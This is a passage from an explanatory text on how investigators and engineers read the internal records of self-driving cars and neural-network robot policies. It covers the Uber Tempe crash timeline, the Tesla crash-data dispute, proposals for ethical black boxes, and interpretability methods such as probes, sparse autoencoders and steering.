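Motional's original planner receives a description of the surrounding objects and generates 146 possible paths. A neural network turns each path and its surroundings into numbers that people can't interpret, and a final layer scores the path by how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones. The first produces eight or ten numbers, depending on the version, each standing for a concept such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".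 The second scores the path from these numbers alone. A dashboard shows the driver the concept numbers as percentages.

The researchers trained the new layers both to recognise labelled situations and to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, the car's driving performance changed by less than 1%.

Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because the concept numbers directly determine the choice of path. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, contrasts them with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate. The numbers are causally faithful, but their labels may not be. Averaged over the concepts, CW-Net was right only 23% of the time when it reported that a concept was present. If the car can drive as well as before using ten numbers that so often fail to match their labels, the numbers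 probably carry information that the labels leave out. The label "Approaching stopped vehicle" has the same weakness as R5's "Detect Human".

The display was still useful on a private test track. The car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the number for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. This ruled out the cone and fits the idea that the planner was reacting to an imaginary vehicle. An engineer could test that idea more directly by holding the number near zero and seeing whether the car drives on.

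Elsewhere, the car stopped just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display pointed to parked cars nearby, and the car set off again once the driver had moved it away from them. This test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concepts run alongside the planner and don't affect its decisions. The display was therefore no more faithful by design than an explanation written afterwards, and the evidence for its explanation came from moving the car.

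In the most revealing case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, so a tester would have recorded only successes. Yet the "close to cyclist" figure stayed below 1%, and the driver gradually became more cautious and switched on self-driving at lower speeds. Engineers later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive that information. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

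MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) overstates what the explanations showed when it credits them with revealing the faulty configuration. A reading below 1% could also have meant that CW-Net was bad at recognising cyclists while the planner handled them well, and the two possibilities could be distinguished only through the later analysis. But the reading gave the driver a good reason for caution that the car's behaviour did not.

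Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of the track tests to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. After seeing the explanations, eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 improved their account of why the car acted as it did. The study had no control group, and it counted becoming more confident in an already correct answer as an improvement.

A study with 100 people provides better evidence. They watched recordings of a car that a person had driven on public roads in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. One group saw CW-Net's concepts, and a control group saw information about the car's motion instead. In surprising situations, people who saw the concepts did better on questions about what information the car was using (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it was acting as it was (1.00), and what it would do if something changed (0.61). A difference of 0.61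 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would outscore a randomly chosen person from the control group about two times in three. In unsurprising situations, the concepts made no significant difference.

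## What do a robot's internal records reveal after an accident?

The driver who grew wary of Motional's car could watch its concept numbers while it drove, but accident investigators have to rely on what the machine recorded at the time. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, its software had recorded how it classified her and where it predicted she would go.

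### 5.6 seconds on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 45 mph. An experimental system installed by Uber was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The car had not braked hard, and there were three obvious explanations. The sensors might have missed the pedestrian. The software might have detected her but predicted that she would stay out of the way. Or it might have predicted the collision and failed to act. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's data to find out which was true. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled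 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), both set out the timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
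| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first label came from the radar and the others from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. So the sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

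### A new object every time

The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which was where the system had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. The system normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

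Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the tracking history and treated the woman as a new object. One position is not enough to calculate a speed, so the system usually predicted at first that she would stay where she was. If it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for another reading, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. Until the last second and a half, neither prediction put her in front of the car.

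Her actual path was easy to predict. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she had moved roughly 10 feet further and just entered the left through lane. The car was still 243 feet away. Given the width of the lanes, continuing in that line at the same speed would put her in the car's lane 3.9 seconds later, just as the car arrived. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and made it build up gradually, but the car could still have stopped in about 140 feet.

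Even the correct label might not have saved her. The system never assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber knew that people jaywalk, since it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. Its test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times without the company changing either rule.

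### The suppressed second

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system didn't warn her that the delay had begun. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

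After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

This delay probably mattered less than the discarded history, though it may be the most shocking detail in the records. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Those limits were a design choice, since the police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

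Volvo had also equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

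The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors it cited were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

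The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

### What the cameras missed

Investigators could have learned much about the operator without any records from the driving software. A camera facing her showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds, but not what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the driving system's tablet and that her phone was in her purse. But the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and streaming companies' records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

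The forward-facing video was misleading on its own. The woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet away. The officer knew what to look for, but the NTSB, which also considered the curve in the road, concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

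The car's records showed when the system detected the woman and how often it changed her label, which ruled out a failure to detect her in the dark. To understand why the label changes mattered, investigators also had to know from the system's design that a new label erased the tracking history. Someone with only the video would probably have inferred that the car failed to detect her, and an engineer who believed this might have installed better sensors and left the prediction rules alone.

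When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions after the label changed and could predict that pedestrians would cross anywhere. It no longer delayed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also brought back the second person it had removed from its test cars about five months before the crash, and installed a camera system that chimed when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company had planned some of the technical changes before the crash, so not all of them resulted from the investigation.

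Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. It reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. Engineers can only rerun a crash this way if the car has stored what its sensors detected. One successful rerun shows that the new software handles this crash, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

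### Whose account of the data?

Uber supplied almost everything the NTSB knew about the driving software. It gave investigators a summary of the relevant events and, when they asked, a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build the timeline. The three members of the group that investigated the automation were an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior adviser from Volvo.

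Outsiders would struggle to interpret a company's private data format without this kind of help, but relying on it makes them dependent on the company they are investigating. The NTSB could check Uber's data on the car's movements against records from Volvo's factory-installed modules, and the two agreed. Nobody had a second record of the labels or predicted paths. Nothing in either report suggests that Uber altered those records, and they made its design look bad, which is some reason to trust them.

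The timeline also lists each label without the reason for it. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The missing goal helps explain the wrong predictions, but not why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle a vehicle.

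Investigators could read the labels because Uber had built its software from separate modules for recognising objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's movements. An end-to-end system might not have produced any labels to record.

### The snapshot on Tesla's servers

People who sue a manufacturer may find it much harder to get the data. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and then two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

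After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make a video of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon tried to obtain this evidence. They began asking for it in May 2023, and Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024, Angulo and the estate got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and discovered that Tesla had had it all along, because the car had sent it after the crash.

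The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to destroy it. Tesla called its failure to find the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately, but held that it had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the snapshot. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case in the plaintiffs' favor, partly because they now had the data and three months to prepare for trial.

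In August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to the company, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla then argued that evidence about the missing data had misled the jury, Fortune (2025) reported. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business group, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July.

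We can't tell from the verdict how much the snapshot influenced the jury. But the dispute shows that a complete record can exist for more than five years while the people who need it can't get it. The plaintiffs recovered it because there was a second copy in the car, which the police held. If the only copy had been on Tesla's servers, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on Tesla to find it.

### A flight recorder for robots

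In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", named after the flight recorder in an aircraft. This standard device would continuously record the robot's internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data, with the time of each entry. Winfield argues in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require one because, without it, finding out what a robot was doing before an accident, and why, is "more or less impossible".

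Winfield's claim is too strong when applied to what a robot was doing, since witnesses and cameras can often show that. In Tempe, for example, the video was enough to show that the car hadn't braked hard. The claim is much more convincing when applied to why a robot acted as it did.

A standard format could also make investigators less dependent on the manufacturer to interpret the data. According to the project list *Publications and useful links*, Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard in 2022 for social robots, which are robots that interact with people. But a standard format doesn't determine who keeps the recorder or who may read it, and in the Tesla case the plaintiffs' main difficulty was getting the file.

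Jirotka led RoboTIPS, a project to develop the recorder and test it in staged accidents. The EPSRC, which had helped bring together the group behind the five rules for robots, funded the project from March 2019 to February 2024, according to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*. The researchers wanted to find out how to investigate robot accidents, how recorded data could help, and how much of the contact between people and robots the recorder needs to log.

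*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these exercises. Volunteers acted out an accident in which one of them was wearing an exoskeleton, a robotic frame attached to the upper body. Other volunteers played the investigators. They interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the data from the ethical black box. They had to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

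RoboTIPS reports that the investigators in the project's pilot exercise correctly deduced what part the robot had played in the accident. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the recorder, because investigators who have both witnesses and a log may not have needed the log. Giving the same accident to a second team with only the witnesses would show how much the log adds. Jirotka herself points out, in an article for the German research institute bidt, that air accident investigators do not rely on the flight recorder alone.

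The recorder also has to store enough detail to tell one failure from another. A 2022 article about the project in The Next Web imagines that somebody falls and calls for help, but their robot doesn't respond. A loud fan might have drowned out the call, or the robot might have had trouble understanding it. If the recorder stored only the robot's decisions, the log could be the same in both cases, with no call for help in it. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the sound itself, or at least its volume and the words the software extracted from it.

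Storing sound would make the log more useful but also more intrusive, because it could contain months of private conversation from somebody's home. The resident has good reason to object to the manufacturer keeping the log, but also to want an independent investigator to be able to read it after a fall. Encrypting the log and requiring consent or a court order to open it might satisfy both concerns.

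The project's publications also include a 2025 paper on psychological accidents involving social robots. In such a case, the log might contain everything the robot said to a person, but it could not show how the person felt, so investigators would still have to ask them.

Even a perfect recorder may not be enough to explain why a robot arm run by a neural network dropped the bowl. It could store every camera image, gripper command and activation from the attempt. An investigator could then find the exact moment when the network sent the command to close the gripper, but the record of the network's internal activity at that moment would be thousands of unlabeled numbers.

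## Can engineers read the inside of a robot controlled by a neural network?

Engineers can find, and sometimes name, patterns in those unlabeled numbers. Most tools for reading an activation treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space. A direction that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "gripper about to close", is called a feature.

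### Three meanings in two numbers

Imagine a layer so small that its activation has only two coordinates, in a network that has to keep track of three things. Suppose training has given each of them a direction of length 1:

- gripper near the bowl: (1, 0)
- gripper about to close: (−0.6, 0.8)
- arm moving down: (−0.6, −0.8)

At a strength of 2, the feature for the gripper being about to close gives the activation (−1.2, 1.6), and the feature for the arm moving down gives (−1.2, −1.6). In this minimal example of superposition, an engineer who looked only at the first coordinate couldn't tell the two situations apart.

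A linear probe avoids this problem by calculating a weighted sum of all the coordinates and comparing it with a threshold. To train one, the engineer records activations at many moments, labels each moment by whether the gripper closed next, and uses a program to find the weights that best separate the two groups. In this example, the weights (−0.6, 0.8) give a sum of 2 when the gripper is about to close, −0.56 when the arm is moving down and −1.2 when the gripper is near the bowl, so a threshold of 1 separates the first case from the other two.

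A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for features without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code f with one number per feature:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as it does in the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions uᵢ, each multiplied by its number in the code:

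x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢuᵢ

For the small layer, suppose the rows of W are the three directions, and b and c are zero. The activation (−1.2, 1.6) gives the sums −1.2, 2 and −0.56, so the code is (0, 2, 0). The decoder multiplies (−0.6, 0.8) by 2, which gives back the original activation.

A real autoencoder has to learn all these values. Training adjusts them to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

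The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty on every feature that is on, and λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, the code (1.2, 3, 1) would be just as good as (0, 2, 0), because both rebuild (−1.2, 1.6) exactly. But (1.2, 3, 1) would wrongly indicate that the gripper was near the bowl and the arm was moving down. The penalty steers training toward the simpler code, whose numbers add up to 2 instead of 5.2.

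The method depends on few features being on at once. If the features for "gripper near the bowl" and "about to close" are both on with strength 2, the activation is (0.8, 1.6) and the code is (0.8, 0.8, 0). The code has the right features on, but at less than half their strength. Real layers have far more coordinates. Ahmed and colleagues studied a layer of OpenVLA with 4,096 coordinates, using an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which about 50 or fewer were on at a time. Even so, on one group of tasks the reconstruction missed about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

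### From directions to names

Training an autoencoder produces unnamed features. A person can name a feature by looking for what the moments when it is strongest have in common. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, did this for random samples of features from OpenVLA and π0.5. They judged 95 of 120 features interpretable, meaning that each responded consistently to a recognisable event or sight.

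People readily find patterns, including ones that later disappear, so Ahmed and colleagues tried to remove human judgment from the process. Their method, MIND, starts with a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". A simulator marks when each concept is true, and a program compares these marks with when a feature fires (exceeds a set level).

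If a feature fires 100 times and the gripper closes next in 92 of those cases, the feature's precision is 92%. If the gripper was about to close at 400 recorded moments in all, the feature fired at 92 of them, so its recall is 23%. MIND names a feature only if its precision is at least 90% and its recall is at least 5%. The name then has to pass the same test on new attempts, and no single attempt may supply more than half of the firings.

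In OpenVLA, names for both states and decisions still held from new starting positions and on a task new to MIND. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to single coordinates, random directions or an untrained copy of the network, no names held. MIND's advantage was smaller in another policy, LingBot-VLA, where single coordinates also matched many of the arm's upcoming movements.

The recall requirement for naming a feature is low, so a feature can keep its name while missing 95% of the cases it describes. When a feature called "gripper near the bowl" fires, that is good evidence that the gripper is near the bowl, but the gripper may also be there when the feature doesn't fire.

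### Information that the robot may not use

Even a reliably named feature may not affect the robot's behaviour. The neurophysiologist imagined by Marom and colleagues found information about obstacles in the robot's nerve signals and wrongly assumed that the robot used it, when its steering didn't depend on those signals. Probes can lead researchers to the same mistake. Ahmed and colleagues trained probes on a copy of π0.5 whose weights had never been trained, so it could not have learned anything about cooking pots or stoves. The probes still read facts about a pot-and-stove task from its vision-language part with a typical accuracy score of 0.87, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. They could do this because enough information from the camera images and joint readings remained as the network processed them.

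Trained robots can also fail to act on information that a probe easily finds in their networks. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, showed that probes could identify with more than 99% accuracy which type of instruction a policy had received. But when the researchers told the policy π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

An engineer has to change a feature and watch what happens to find out whether a policy uses it. This causal intervention is called steering. In the small example, suppose the gripper is near the bowl and the activation is (2, 0). Adding twice the "about to close" direction gives (0.8, 1.6). If the gripper then closes, and an equally large push in a random direction doesn't make it close, later parts of the network must respond to the "about to close" direction.

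In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) matched a network's internal activity to words in its vocabulary to find directions in that activity related to how fast and which way the robot moves. They used these directions to change the behaviour of π0 and OpenVLA while the models ran, without retraining, and demonstrated the method in simulation and on a real robot arm. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used probes to read a quantity from the network's internal activity, then changed that activity only as much as needed to bring the quantity to the desired value.

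Steering can also test an interpretation. Swann and colleagues found a feature in π0.5 that was on whenever the gripper was lined up above an object. When they turned it up, the arm went to the correct object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature was on while the arm carried something towards its destination. Turning that one up made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way. Both results fit the interpretations, but Swann and colleagues tried each feature on only three tasks and described the movements rather than counting how often they occurred.

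Ahmed and colleagues held one feature of OpenVLA at one and a half times its highest recorded value and measured how often the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for. For 12 of 14 movements, the arm moved that way 0% to 25% of the time without the intervention and 92% to 100% of the time with it. Holding other features at the same multiple, or adding a random vector of the same size, never raised this share by more than 8 percentage points.

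In the same test on π0.5, one feature reliably indicated that the arm was about to move in a certain direction, but turning it up reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for every direction inside the network that they had chosen because it predicted an action, including those from probes trained with labels. The features that did push the arm the right way had been labelled with the opposite movement, and those labels were right at most 37% of the time. The best features for predicting this robot's movement were therefore not the ones to turn up to produce it, and an engineer who relied on the labels for a repair would have made the robot worse.

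### Task A's activations, scene B's objects

Grant and colleagues replaced the output of entire layers, rather than changing one direction at a time as steering does. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully carried out task A. Then they ran the policy in scene B with the instruction for task B, and at every step overwrote the activations in certain layers with the recorded ones. They reasoned that if the recorded activations represented a goal, such as putting the soup in the basket, the robot would apply that goal to the objects in scene B, and if they represented a path, the robot would repeat its movements from task A.

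The full study includes more than 420,000 rollouts, with six models of between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. To decide which task an attempt followed, Grant and colleagues compared the direction of its actions with those in the recording and those in an ordinary attempt at task B. Their main figures leave out near ties, which makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Attempts | Followed task A, without near ties | Followed task A, with near ties | Completed task B |
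|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (from arm velocity) | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

Some of the figures with near ties come from fewer attempts. The sixth model, ACT, takes no instructions. Overwriting its activations at the chosen point had no effect on its actions, so we can't learn anything about goals or paths from it.

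Injection clearly disrupted task B in all five models in the table. It made π0.5 follow task A almost every time, but SmolVLA and GR00T only about half the time. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to how it mixes vision and action throughout the network. The intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, because the model's software let them overwrite only part of what each layer passes on.

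The 99.6% result for π0.5 is less remarkable than it sounds. The model has a backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that generates the movements. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every position that produces an action. After those layers, little remains except a fixed conversion into movements. The model also starts each action from random noise, and when they reused the noise from the recording as well, it produced exactly the recorded action. The experiment therefore comes close to playing back a recording, which would make the robot follow path A whatever is in front of it.

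The same problem affects their tests on a real arm. They trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, including stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. When they told the arm to move the toy but injected the activations for stacking, it reached for the blocks in all 26 attempts. When they told it to stack the blocks but injected the activations for moving the toy, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 attempts, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never did the wrong task without injection, and did so only once in 48 attempts when they injected random activations of the same size.

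Then they took the object that the arm had picked up in the recording and moved it 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 attempts with injection, the arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on air or, if a different block was there, picked that up and stacked it instead. Without injection, the same policy reached the object in its new place. The test therefore shows that the injected activations specify a movement to a fixed place, but not that the robot had memorised positions or normally ignores where things are.

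Better evidence of memorised positions comes from ordinary tests, which don't require access to the inside of the network. Zhou and colleagues, for example, caused failures by moving objects in LIBERO. Grant and colleagues found that on one long task, π0.5 failed with all 25 of a consecutive group of starting layouts, but succeeded with 23 and 20 of 25 in the groups on either side. They also changed the object named in the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and found no significant change in where the arm ended up.

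### Replacing the instruction from inside

An experiment in the same paper is more informative about how π0.5 works, because the action expert can still respond to the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then edited the backbone's activations at the positions of those words.

| What the policy received | Successful attempts out of 150 |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
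| Filler words | 12 |
| Filler words, with activations from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler words, with one direction added for the chosen task | 113 |
| Filler words, with a random direction added | 6 |
| Filler words, with another task's direction added | 2 |

Adding a single direction to one layer's activations restored most of the effect of an instruction. The policy still had to turn this goal into suitable movements, so it can't have just replayed recorded ones. But Grant and colleagues calculated the edits from attempts in the same scene, so they didn't test whether the restored goal would guide the arm to an object that had been moved. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, the instruction and actions in a single stack of layers.

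Grant and colleagues conclude that in models with two parts, the backbone selects the goal and the action expert works out the movement. They advise engineers to suspect the action expert if a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, and the backbone if it never commits to a movement. This is a sensible starting point for diagnosis, but the researchers caused the failures they studied by injecting activations, and natural failures may not divide so neatly between the two parts.

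Researchers already disagree about the cause of one kind of natural failure. Huang and colleagues saw π0.5 fail on real robots when objects moved, and blamed changes in the part that processes images. Grant and colleagues cite this study but argue that the fault must lie later, in the part that produces actions, because their probes recover the relevant information with more than 99% accuracy. This argument is weak because the figure appears to come from probes that identify the type of instruction, which has little to do with whether the network locates a moved object correctly. Even a probe that found the right location wouldn't show that the network was using it.

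### Are most features memorised?

A policy's features might show that it has memorised its training examples. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it turns on in short bursts at similar events in many different episodes. They call it memorised if it stays on for much of an episode, but only in one episode or a few similar ones. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two sets of training data, then trained a simple classifier to sort the rest using four statistics, including how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays on.

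The classifier labelled 97% of π0.5's features as memorised when the model had trained on LIBERO, which has few scenes, and 89% when it had trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of recordings from real robots. For OpenVLA, the share was more than 99%. Swann and colleagues advise readers to compare these shares with each other instead of relying on any one of them. The comparison suggests that more varied training produces more general features.

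Swann and colleagues examined four of the few general features in π0.5 and found them in more than 99% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or object. One turned on at each grasp and placement, so it had two bursts of activity when the robot moved one object and four when it moved two. In a DROID recording, another feature had 16 bursts while the robot moved eight bottles. Such general features are useful for monitoring a robot but hard to use for repairing it, because changing one to fix the grasp in one task may affect the grasp in all the others.

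Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found so few general features because they averaged the activations of a whole camera frame into one list of numbers before training their autoencoder. Averaging mixes together what the network computes for each patch of the image, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action. Ahmed and colleagues kept these separate, and report finding many features whose names remain accurate on new episodes.

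The two results conflict less than this suggests. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in any of Ahmed and colleagues' autoencoders kept a label for a state or decision when the starting positions changed. That is less than 0.4%, about the share that Swann and colleagues classified as general. The other features aren't necessarily memorised, since they may respond to something that wasn't on the list of concepts. But the same model could have dozens of general features and thousands of memorised ones.

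Ahmed and colleagues found far more on π0.5. Their monitor uses 4,425 named features, which cover only 31 concepts. But they tested those names on new layouts of the same four tasks, so the names may not apply to other tasks. Swann and colleagues' classifier can err in the opposite direction, by counting a feature as memorised because the event it responds to is rare in the data, even if the feature would respond to that event anywhere. Applying both tests to the same autoencoder would show how much of the disagreement comes from averaging and how much from the definitions.

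Grant and colleagues provide some evidence that averaging discards information π0.5 needs, as Ahmed and colleagues suspected. They replaced activations in π0.5 with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. In the action expert, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts when the autoencoder treated each position separately, but only 3% when it averaged the positions. Averaging also reduced success to zero in the earlier layers of the backbone, including the layer that Swann and colleagues studied most closely. However, the features that survive averaging can still steer the arm.

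### What works on one network may fail on another

The same comparison gave different results for other models. Averaging made almost no difference in SmolVLA but raised success from 51% to 80% in X-VLA, so an engineer can't assume that an inspection method that preserves one robot's behaviour will preserve another's. Grant and colleagues also found in a small test that the damage to OpenVLA-OFT largely disappeared when they kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

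Engineers also can't judge an autoencoder only by how accurately it rebuilds activations. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that captured 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer of OpenVLA. When they put its reconstructions into the running policy, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. In π0.5, the reconstructions were often less accurate, but the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried.

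Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models express actions. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens and chooses each token from 256 possible values. A small error can change which value it chooses, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. In the failed attempts, the arm typically nearly stopped, so the camera image stayed the same and the policy kept repeating its mistake. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a small internal error usually causes only a small movement error. Reading OpenVLA's activations without replacing them, as MIND's monitor does, avoids this problem.

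The effect of removing a feature also depends on the model and on where in the model the feature is. Jin and colleagues suppressed features that changed at important moments in a movement, such as a grasp or a release. In OpenVLA, suppressing single features reduced success. The backbone of π0.5 hardly responded to changes in single features, but suppressing almost any set of features chosen for high activity or for changing at important moments made its action expert fail.

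Grant and colleagues found that removing single features related to a concept had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. They think several features probably carry the same information, so the others make up for the missing one. The lack of effect therefore doesn't show that the policy didn't need the concept. A total collapse is also hard to interpret, because removing almost anything from a delicate layer may break the policy. The most convincing interventions change the behaviour in a specific way that the engineer predicted, such as making the robot hover above a bowl.

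### Too early, or in the wrong place?

Engineers could accept many of these limits if inspection helped them deal with failures. Ahmed and colleagues use their named features to raise an alarm and to explain it. At each step, MIND's monitor records whether each feature is on, how much of the recent past it has been on, and how often it has switched. The monitor combines these numbers into a score and raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

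They compared this with a similar monitor that reads the full activation instead of named features. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. On π0.5 in simulation, the AUROC was 0.991 for the named features and 0.988 for the full activation, a difference well within the margin of error. At the chosen threshold, the monitor using named features caught about 76 of 77 failures, compared with 73 for the full activation, and raised about three false alarms in 88 successful attempts, compared with five. Its typical alarm came 10 steps after the attempt had started to go wrong, compared with 25 steps for the full activation.

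On OpenVLA the two monitors were also about equal. On a real arm running π0.5, neither of the main versions was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong. Named features therefore usually detect failures about as well as unnamed numbers, but not much better. Their advantage is that an engineer can read them.

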